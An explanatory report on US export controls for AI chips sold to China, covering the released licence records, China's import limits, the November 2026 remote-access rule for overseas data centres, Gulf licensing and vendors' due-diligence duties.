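Licensing records are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish those for accelerators bound for China, using a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. In a press release, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), the committee put the requests at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives a breakdown of the largest:

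| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| DiDi | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | none listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | none listed |

ByteDance and Tencent were to receive their AMD chips through wholly owned subsidiaries. The approvals in the table add up to 572,000 chips, so BIS approved roughly 308,000 more for other buyers.

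AMD had approval to sell at least 300,000 chips, more than a third of the total approved. If all of these were MI325Xs, the cap would require AMD to ship 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could deliver all 300,000. AMD does not publish unit sales by model, so outsiders cannot check whether it came close.

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked for. In Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, argues from this ratio that BIS was not approving everything it was asked to. But seven of the nine entries in the table are for exactly 75,000 chips, which suggests that BIS limited how many chips each vendor could sell to each buyer. The low approval rate could therefore reflect these limits rather than how carefully BIS examined the buyers.

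Four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. They account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 per cent. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called the proportion "astonishing" in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review.

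Being on that list does not in itself prevent an export. The list mainly restricts the Defense Department's own contracts, while the January rule excludes "military end users", which the EAR define separately. Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, although Tencent had been on it since January 2025. BIS could lawfully decide that Tencent was not a military end user, but it needed a good reason, because the Defense Department, which also reviews licences, had already linked Tencent to the Chinese military.

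The committee also said that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Brian Mast, its Republican chairman, objected in particular to two intermediaries that Nvidia had named, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment. Mast said it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales through them, but he did not say that it had.

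The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants. Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The tables are dated 11 May, five months after Trump's announcement, so Nvidia must have counted from an earlier date or included later stages of the process.

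### Pressure on the reviewers

On the day the committee released the records, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that two of them said Kessler had in some cases told staff to approve exports despite objections from other departments. A few days earlier, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) had reported that the department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

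A BIS spokesperson, responding to CNBC's questions about the House records, said that licensing decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies". This is consistent with The Information's account, because the 1995 order allows BIS to consult a department and then overrule it at the first stage. A department that objected could have appealed, so if the account is accurate, the objecting departments did not appeal, they appealed and lost, or BIS did not follow the procedure. A failure to appeal would be the least troubling explanation for BIS, but it would mean that the main safeguard against a hurried approval went unused.

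### Why approved chips did not arrive

The tables of 11 May mark the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told the House committee in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The first sizeable deliveries became public in August, when the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

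Most of the delay came from Beijing. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, must approve every purchase of H200s case by case. According to The Information, Chinese officials told several companies in July that they could buy limited numbers for training models, and that total approvals might stay below 200,000. That is less than a quarter of what BIS had approved by May. The officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models.

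The distinction makes sense for a government that wants to support its own chip industry without holding back its AI companies. Chinese chips still cannot match the H200 for training, so a complete ban would slow the development of the country's best models. Running models is less demanding, and this work brings in enough chip orders to help domestic suppliers grow. Huawei or another Chinese designer loses a sale for every H200 that a Chinese company uses to run models.

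Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips was strong. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the US controls.

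Beijing had used other means to discourage purchases before the H200 became available. In July 2025, two weeks after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security weaknesses in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors". Officials then urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

China's competition regulator began investigating Nvidia in December 2024 over its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The regulator had approved the purchase in 2020 on several conditions, including that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's anti-monopoly law, but didn't explain how. If the finding concerned supply, Nvidia would have been in a difficult position, because US law barred it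 from selling its best chips to those customers. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies. The case did not itself block any imports, but it gave Beijing a way to pressure Nvidia outside customs.

### Why chips were waiting in Hong Kong

Some reports on the August deliveries seemed to contradict the US rule. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to Chinese companies' sites abroad, but James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. This could suggest that the United States had licensed the chips for those sites.

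Chinese regulators wanted to keep most of the H200s off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong instead. The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an export from the United States to a data centre there can still qualify for case-by-case review, just as one to Shanghai can, but an export to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia cannot.

The Financial Times put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. That is more than the 75,000 Nvidia chips in the largest individual approvals, but less than the 150,000 chips that Tencent and ByteDance could each receive from Nvidia and AMD combined.

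By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Hong Kong's data centres do not have enough spare power to run that many. At up to 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. BIS's approvals by May, minus AMD's share, covered at most about 580,000 Nvidia chips, so a lawful stock of 600,000 would require further approvals after that.

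Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 H200s, or roughly a seventh of the maximum BIS could have approved for the company by May. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

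The halt was Nvidia's decision, and BIS continued to cite the January rule as the basis for H200 licensing. After the committee released the records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

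## What rules apply to data centres outside China?

A company in Shanghai can train a model on accelerators in Malaysia without importing them, by renting them from a data centre's operator. It uploads its data and programs over the internet and downloads the finished model. The distance hardly slows the work, because the heaviest traffic runs between chips inside the building. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply accelerators to a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. Until 19 November 2026, it did not generally restrict Chinese companies' rental of the same chips from other owners.

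### Why renting was lawful

The EAR control goods, software and technology, but computing time is a service. BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Foreign customers could also use software on a remote server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

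Malaysia and Singapore suited this arrangement because sellers generally needed no licence to ship accelerators to local companies. A Malaysian operator could buy a thousand H100s and rent them all to a Chinese company. However, a seller could not supply chips that it knew would help develop weapons of mass destruction or serve military intelligence, and BIS warned in May 2025 that this could include chips used to train models for Chinese companies. A vendor that saw no sign of such a purpose could go ahead with the sale.

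The law therefore treated two very similar arrangements differently. Suppose a Chinese company wanted its engineers in Shanghai to log in to 1,000 H100s in a building in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Under the headquarters rule, the seller needed a licence if the company's Singaporean subsidiary bought the servers and paid the building's owner for space and power, but not if the owner bought the same servers and rented them to the subsidiary.

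### Did the headquarters rule lapse in 2025?

For a year, many companies were also unsure whether Chinese subsidiaries could buy the chips. BIS introduced the headquarters rule in its October 2023 revision, which took effect on 17 November that year. It put the rule in § 744.23 of the EAR, a section about end uses, and applied it to every chip and computer covered by 3A090.a, 3A090.b and the matching computer entries.

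The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for the more powerful chips everywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) summarises these as an exemption for the first, a presumption of approval for the second and a presumption of denial for the third, which included China. The rule was also meant to limit Chinese companies' use of offshore data centres. The worldwide requirement made a separate one for Chinese subsidiaries abroad unnecessary for the powerful chips, so BIS moved that part of the headquarters rule into the new system, in § 742.6.

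After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, the only text in the regulations that required a licence to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore was text that the rule had added.

BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the headquarters rule had applied throughout. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), it reasoned that the headquarters rule predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements had never covered it.

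Others thought there had been a real gap. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department's May 2025 announcement had created the gap, and that nobody knew how many chips had gone through it. The law firm Crowell & Moring was more cautious and wrote that the guidance had closed an "ambiguity".

BIS has the better of the legal argument. The text of the regulations never stopped requiring a licence, and an announcement about enforcement could not change that text. A gap would also have produced an odd result, because BIS had left the requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips in its original place. Chinese subsidiaries abroad would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for the stronger ones. And in the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, BIS said it was keeping a presumption of denial for companies abroad with a Chinese parent,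 which would make little sense if their suppliers needed no licence. (A determined vendor could answer that the sentence had a narrower purpose. Some countries, such as Saudi Arabia, needed a licence for accelerators even before the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS might have meant only Chinese subsidiaries there.)

The vendors' better argument is that it was unfair of BIS to tell companies to ignore part of a regulation and then take more than a year to explain which part. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 by deciding that BIS's announcement was itself a "rule" that BIS had to submit to Congress before it could formally take effect (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). Taken literally, this would mean the whole AI Diffusion Rule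 was still in force, including the worldwide licence requirement that BIS had told everyone to disregard. Rosenbaum and Levitt expected little practical effect, since the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

In one significant concession, BIS said that, until further notice, "bona fide" data centre operators did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of the guidance. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), this covers data centres that may have received chips without the necessary licence. Without the concession, a vendor that repaired such a server could have broken the law a second time, because the EAR forbid a company to service an item it knows was involved in an earlier violation. But BIS did not define "bona fide" or say how long the concession would last, so operators could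 not safely base their plans on it.

### The rule of November 2026

The guidance did not cover renting. BIS closed that gap with its rule on remote access, which it called a "logical extension of existing controls". BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, had never seen that happen before. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual round of public comments before a rule takes effect.

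A seller now needs a licence if it knows that accelerators are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. The data centre itself can be anywhere abroad, although Johnson describes the restriction as covering data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad.

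The requirement covers 3A090 chips (except memory sold separately), 4A090 computers, related items that also fall under another entry, and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster points out that the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

#### How much computing power is "significant"?

The threshold is an aggregate TPP, summed over all the chips, of more than 12,000,000. At 15,832 each, 757 H200s come to 11,984,824 and the 758th takes the total over the limit. With more powerful chips, a customer reaches the limit sooner:

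| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the threshold | Complete eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 71 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 333 | 41 |
| AMD MI350X | 55,365 | 216 | 27 |

Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. At a TPP of 36,000 per chip, a rack has a total of about 2.6 million, so a Chinese customer could rent up to four racks without triggering the requirement.

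That is a small fraction of what companies now use to train their largest models, but still useful. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3 on its 2,048 H800s. On 757 H200s, each with the same TPP as an H800, the run would take roughly five months instead of two. The threshold would slow down a Chinese company that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 work in a rented data centre, and it would make training a much larger model impractical.

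TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work done. On the face of it, a customer that rents 1,000 H200s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, although the second does far more computing.

#### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data so that they work as one. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several connected buildings. The rule covers training spread across buildings, because the connection that lets their chips work on one model also makes the buildings count as linked.

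BIS said it wanted to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but the threshold is much better suited to limiting training. A company can put a complete copy of a finished model in each of ten data centres and have each copy answer its own users. If the sites have separate operators and no links, the company could rent 700 H200s at each, or 7,000 in total, without any site passing the threshold.

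Operators also have to decide whether to add together the computing power supplied to several Chinese customers at one site. BIS refers in one place to power supplied to "an entity" and in another to "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H200s each would exceed the limit only if the operator combined them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest, and suggests companies raise the counting rules in comments to BIS.

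#### Exceptions and existing services

An operator can rely on the exemption for commercial recommender systems only if it knows what its customer is running. Many cloud operators deliberately avoid looking, because customers pay them to keep their data private.

Data centres that were already supplying more than the threshold before the rule came out must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 (90 days after 19 November 2026) or "face future export restrictions". BIS's licensing procedure can take up to 90 days, so an operator that waits even a few weeks to apply might miss the deadline. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to make any changes before the deadline.

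### Licences for five more countries

The rule has a separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The requirement also applies to transfers within these countries, so a Malaysian operator may need a licence to sell its used servers to another company in Malaysia.

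The exclusion for buyers with a US headquarters or parent applies only if the seller files reports, which Stan says are monthly. If Microsoft builds a data centre in Johor, its supplier can deliver without waiting for BIS to approve each shipment, but a Malaysian company building next door has to wait. The exclusion doesn't cover remote access, so Microsoft's supplier would still need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would rent more than the threshold.

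### A sale to a Malaysian operator

Suppose a Malaysian operator orders 250 servers with eight H200s each, or 2,000 chips, from an American server maker. The operator plans to rent half of them to a Singapore-registered company owned by an online retailer in Hangzhou.

The server maker needs a licence to ship to Malaysia in any case, because the operator is not American. It must also find out who owns the operator. If the ultimate parent is Chinese, the headquarters rule applies to the whole order and BIS will presume that it should refuse the licence.

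If the operator really is Malaysian, the server maker must next establish who the tenant is. The Singaporean address doesn't show who owns the tenant, so the server maker has to trace the ownership to Hangzhou. BIS expects "robust due diligence" that covers both direct and indirect ownership or control. The server maker has no contract with the tenant, so it will usually depend on the operator for the lease, the shareholders' names and any supporting documents.

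The server maker must then work out how much computing power the tenant will get. A thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, which is above the threshold, so the remote-access requirement applies as well. If the tenant wanted only 700, the total would be 11,082,400 and the sale would seem to fall below it. But the server maker would also have to ask about chips that the operator already has. If the tenant were renting another 100 H200s in a linked building, the total would rise to 12,665,600, which is over the threshold.

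If the tenant will use all the chips to recommend products to shoppers, the remote-access requirement doesn't apply, but the Malaysian one still does. The server maker should also ask who will own the machines. If the tenant buys 100 of the servers itself and rents only floor space, it is the end user of their 800 chips, and the headquarters rule applies from the first chip.

#### If the tenant arrives later

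Now suppose that the operator expected to serve Malaysian banks, the server maker had good reason to believe this, and BIS approved the sale on that basis. The Singaporean company signs its lease eight months after delivery. The server maker has not broken the remote-access rule, because the licence requirement depends on what it knew when it made the sale.

The operator is now responsible for getting a licence, because the new lease changes the chips' end use. That change counts as an in-country transfer, even though the chips never move. The rule applies even if the current owner bought the servers second-hand and has never dealt with the American company.

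If the server maker later learns that the operator's tenant is using the chips without a licence, it risks a violation of its own if it repairs those servers or supplies parts for them. It would also need a licence to sell the operator any new servers that it knew would serve the same tenant above the threshold.

BIS may find it hard to collect a fine from a Malaysian operator with no assets in the United States, but it can restrict the operator's future supplies by putting it on the Entity List or temporarily prohibiting exports to it. A data centre that can't buy the next generation of chips will gradually lose its customers. But BIS has to discover the tenant first, and the operator, which is best placed to report the lease, earns money from it.

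### Licences for buyers in the Gulf

The United States has instead negotiated with a few large buyers in the Gulf and their governments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. Each allowance is more than a hundred times the computing power above which the remote-access rule applies. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. G42 had already begun removing Chinese equipment and had sold its stakes in Chinese companies after American officials raised concerns about its links with China.

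For the United Arab Emirates, BIS has since replaced some individual licences with a list of approved organisations. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. Accelerators for the country still need a licence unless the company that receives them and all the end users are on the list and have approval for these chips. The list includes three groups:

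- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors.
- Subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies.
- Two AI companies based in the Emirates, whose approval runs out on 6 April 2027 unless they "become US companies" or BIS decides otherwise.

BIS did not explain what a company must do to become American. It might have to move its headquarters, sell a majority of its shares to Americans or do something else. The two companies' approval lasts 270 days and the condition for keeping it is unclear, which gives Washington considerable influence over how they are run. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving one other company, but that company's suppliers still have to apply for each licence.

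Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built special compliance systems to meet the conditions of earlier approvals. These conditions covered physical security, cybersecurity and measures against diversion, and the firm expects them to influence what the US government asks of other companies in the region. Saudi Arabia has no comparable list, so Humain's suppliers still depend on individual licences.

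BIS stated that companies on the approved list must still follow the end-use and end-user restrictions in part 744 of the EAR. It later added the remote-access requirement to that part, as § 744.24. An approved Emirati company that wanted to rent 1,000 H200s to a Chinese customer would therefore still have to go to BIS.

Sales under this approach are easier to supervise than those in Southeast Asia. American officials can visit a few very large sites, and the Emirati government has made its own commitments to protect the technology, partly to secure a planned 5-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. But BIS does not review individual shipments to approved companies, so if it has misjudged one of them, many chips could arrive before anyone noticed.

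### What operators and lawyers object to

The objection backed by the most money concerns services that began before November 2026. Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. Operators can point to the opinions of 2009 and 2014, on which the whole cloud industry relied. They can also quote BIS's description of the requirement as a "new control" and argue that BIS would probably not have needed one if existing controls already covered renting. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

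BIS could reply that some of these arrangements were never ordinary cloud services. The headquarters rule requires a licence for chips that are "for" a company with a Chinese parent. If an operator bought 5,000 chips to a Chinese company's specifications and promised it all of them for five years, BIS could reasonably say that the chips were for that company, even though the operator bought them. The argument is far weaker against an operator with hundreds of customers, only a few of them Chinese. The 2009 opinion would protect that operator well, and punishing it for past services would be hard to justify.

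The threat of "future export restrictions" may let BIS avoid arguing over whether an operator broke the law, because it can refuse the operator a licence in 2027 without proving a violation in 2025. Operators find a refusal less frightening than a fine, but it is also harder to challenge in court.

Operators in the five countries also complain that the exclusion for American buyers favours their largest competitors. A cloud company from Seattle can promise a customer in Kuala Lumpur a delivery date, while a local one cannot until BIS has approved its order. The argument for the exclusion is that BIS can demand records from an American parent company and fine it if they are false, so the risk of diversion is lower. That is a fair reason for treating the two differently, but an honest Malaysian operator still has to wait because of a risk that other companies created, and it has no obvious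 way to earn the same treatment.

The rule may also expose companies to pressure from Beijing. On 17 November China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If an operator drops a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS, China could retaliate against its other business there, but if it keeps the tenant, it could lose its supply of American chips.

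## What must a vendor find out about its buyers?

Under the EAR, a vendor may generally believe what a customer tells it and need not investigate every buyer. If something about the deal looks suspicious, however, the vendor must ask questions before shipping. How much it must find out therefore depends on what it already knows, as the regulations define knowledge.

### What counts as knowledge

Since 1996 the EAR's definition of knowledge has included "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, according to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog. The same definition applies where the rules use phrases such as "reason to know" or "reason to believe". Under this definition, officials can infer awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts.

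This standard depends on what the seller was aware of, so a company that was only careless may fall outside it. In 2004 BIS proposed also holding sellers responsible for what a "reasonable person" would have realised, and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". The current definition keeps the older, narrower wording.

However, a licence requirement that depends on the destination applies whatever the seller believes. A US appeals court held in 1993 that the government can fine an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules. Knowledge matters most for restrictions on end uses and end users, such as the remote-access rule, and in criminal cases, where prosecutors must prove that the violation was wilful.

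Suppose a server maker sells 125 servers, each with eight H200s, to a data centre operator in Japan. Japan is not one of the countries for which accelerators need a licence. But 1,000 H200s are more than the remote-access rule allows, so the seller needs a licence if it knows that a Chinese company will rent them all. Some months after delivery, a company from Shenzhen does exactly that. Whether the sale was lawful depends on what happened beforehand:

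- The operator said its customers would be Japanese carmakers and universities, and nothing the server maker saw contradicted this. The sale was lawful without a licence.
- The operator said the same, but a salesman had an email from it naming the Shenzhen company as tenant for all the servers. The sale was unlawful, even if the compliance staff never saw the email, because BIS can treat an employee's knowledge as the company's.
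- The salesman suspected the truth and told the operator not to mention its tenants. BIS calls this "self-blinding". It does not protect the company and usually counts against it when BIS sets a penalty.

The Shenzhen company gets the same computing power in all three cases.

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* explains how exporters should act under this standard. A seller has no general duty to verify a customer's statements unless there is a red flag, in which case it must inquire and then reconsider everything it has learned. If it still has doubts, it should abandon the sale or give BIS the facts, for instance in a licence application. A seller that ships despite an unexplained red flag risks a finding that it had knowledge when it shipped.

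### The warning signs BIS has published

The supplement lists 29 red flags. Many could apply to any export, such as a customer that offers cash for very expensive equipment, declines routine installation or gives a freight company as the final destination. Others are more specific to the chip trade. One is uncertainty about who will ultimately own or use the items ordered. BIS applies this flag particularly to accelerators, because their sellers would typically know who the final owner or user is. Another is a new customer whose senior managers or engineers also work for a company on the Entity List.

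BIS has a separate red flag for foundries, which may not know how fast a customer's chip will run but can estimate how many transistors it contains. BIS tells a foundry to investigate if a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country wants a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The foundry can multiply the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. At 130 million per square millimetre, a 350-square-millimetre die can hold at most 45.5 billion, which is below the threshold. A 500-square-millimetre die could hold 65 billion, so the foundry would have to make a closer estimate from the design files. If several of its dies will share a package, the foundry has to add their transistor counts together.

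BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) added eleven red flags for accelerators and recommended seven checks. Most of the red flags concern who the buyer is. Sellers should look more closely at a large order for a residential address, a company with little or no presence online, an address shared with a listed organisation, or an "end user" whose premises turn out to be a law office or a shipping company. They should also look more closely if they cannot find out where the chips will be installed or where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. A data centre should be able to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, and a cloud provider should be able to confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

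Two of the new red flags concern purchase history, and together they cover most of the market. BIS wants sellers to notice customers that received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, such as an AI company founded in 2023. It also wants them to notice customers that had received some but have bought significantly more since, such as a cloud company that expanded during the AI boom. These flags are little help to compliance staff deciding which orders to refuse, but they give BIS a reason to expect some inquiry into nearly every large sale.

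The recommended checks are for new customers and cloud providers, especially those outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should find out when the buyer was founded, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. The seller should also tell the buyer about the licence rules before doing business and get signed statements from the buyer and the data centre.

BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. A server with eight H200s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, excluding cooling. The 10-megawatt threshold now looks too high, because the remote-access threshold that BIS set eighteen months later is equivalent to about 758 H200s, which need only about one megawatt. A vendor that closely checked only sites above 10 megawatts would miss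 many smaller ones where a Chinese tenant could trigger the licence requirement.

The checks are only recommendations, but a vendor takes a risk by ignoring them. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* says that another BIS notice from the same day, on Huawei's Ascend chips, "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". The red flags can have a similar effect, because a company will struggle to argue that it did not recognize a warning sign BIS had published. This also applies outside the United States. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the 2025 guidance mentions foreign cloud providers, whereas earlier rules and guidance referred only to American ones.

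### An order in the compliance department

Suppose the Japanese order reaches the server maker through a distributor in Osaka, and the operator is a new customer founded in 2023.

Compliance staff usually begin with **list screening**. They check the names and addresses of the distributor, the operator and their directors against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the restricted-party lists of several US departments. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that BIS encourages this alongside thorough research into unfamiliar customers. Screening software finds exact matches in seconds but cannot recognise a newly registered front company. It also misses some real matches and raises many false alarms because Chinese names can be written in Latin letters in several ways.

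The server maker must next check the operator's **ownership**. Japan's public company register lists directors but usually not shareholders, so the server maker has to ask the operator for its shareholder list and trace each large owner to an ultimate parent. This can reveal a parent company in Hangzhou, but it will not reveal that a Japanese businessman holds his shares for somebody else under a private agreement.

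The operator then signs an **end-user statement**. BIS suggests that it give the installation address, the intended use, the headquarters of the buyer and end user, and the classification of the goods. A cloud provider should also declare that it isn't giving companies with Chinese headquarters access to the chips to train models. Staff can compare the answers with one another, and a telephone number from the wrong country may expose a clumsy fraud, but a competent fraud will pass. The statement's main uses are to attach a named person's signature to any false answers and to show later that the vendor asked. A refusal to sign may itself be a red flag.

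A **site and power check** is harder to cheat. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the data centre or use independent auditors. The 125 servers need about 1.3 megawatts. If the building has only 400 kilowatts to spare, it can run 39 of them, and the operator has to explain what it will do with the other 86. But a visit before delivery shows only that the servers could run there, and a smuggler can rent a suitable building for a few months.

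The distributor contract should require the distributor to name the end user, keep records and pass the export restrictions on to its own customers. It may also let the server maker inspect the distributor's books. These terms entitle the server maker to information it could not otherwise demand. They do little to stop a distributor from lying, since the server maker can end the contract only after it discovers the lie, and by then the chips may be gone. Even an honest distributor cannot yet name an end user when it orders chips to hold in stock.

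If any of these checks raises a doubt, the compliance staff put the order on a **shipment hold**, which stops the warehouse from releasing it. A hold can stop a diversion only if the staff can keep it in place when a sales manager wants the revenue before the end of the quarter. According to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, prosecutors allege that the defendants pressured Supermicro's compliance staff to approve shipments and deceived its auditors with replica servers.

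In an **after-sale audit**, an auditor compares the serial numbers in the data centre's racks with those on the delivery note. This can reveal missing servers, at least if the auditor tests that the machines work and does not give the operator weeks to prepare. To find out who is using the servers over the network, the auditor would also need the operator's customer records, which the operator may have promised to keep confidential.

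A vendor that loses confidence in a customer can put it on an internal "no sell" list. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Nvidia did this with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, after US investigators requested its sales records in May 2025. A vendor can act on a suspicion long before BIS has enough evidence to put a company on the Entity List. But an internal list does not bind other vendors, and the customer may buy again through a distributor or under a new name.

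If the audit finds that 20 servers have disappeared, the server maker can make a **voluntary self-disclosure** to BIS. This usually reduces any penalty, and since 2024 BIS has treated deliberately concealing a significant apparent violation as an aggravating factor. The serial numbers and names in the disclosure may also help BIS find the people who took the servers. A vendor that never audits its customers is unlikely to discover such problems, so it will have little to disclose.

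### When listed companies own the buyer

BIS originally applied the Entity List only to organisations named on it. A listed company could therefore try to buy through an unlisted subsidiary, and the seller had to decide whether the subsidiary was acting for its parent. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, often called the 50% rule, was meant to replace that judgement with a fixed ownership threshold. It extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations. It applies the same test to BIS's list of military end users and to some companies under Treasury sanctions.

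A vendor must add up the stakes of all listed owners. Kharon, which sells data for screening customers, gives the example of listed companies A and B, which own 35 and 15 per cent of company C. Together they own 50 per cent, so C is restricted. If C owns half of company D, D is restricted too, even though A and B indirectly own only 25 per cent of it. If A sold one percentage point of C to an unlisted buyer, neither C nor D would meet the test.

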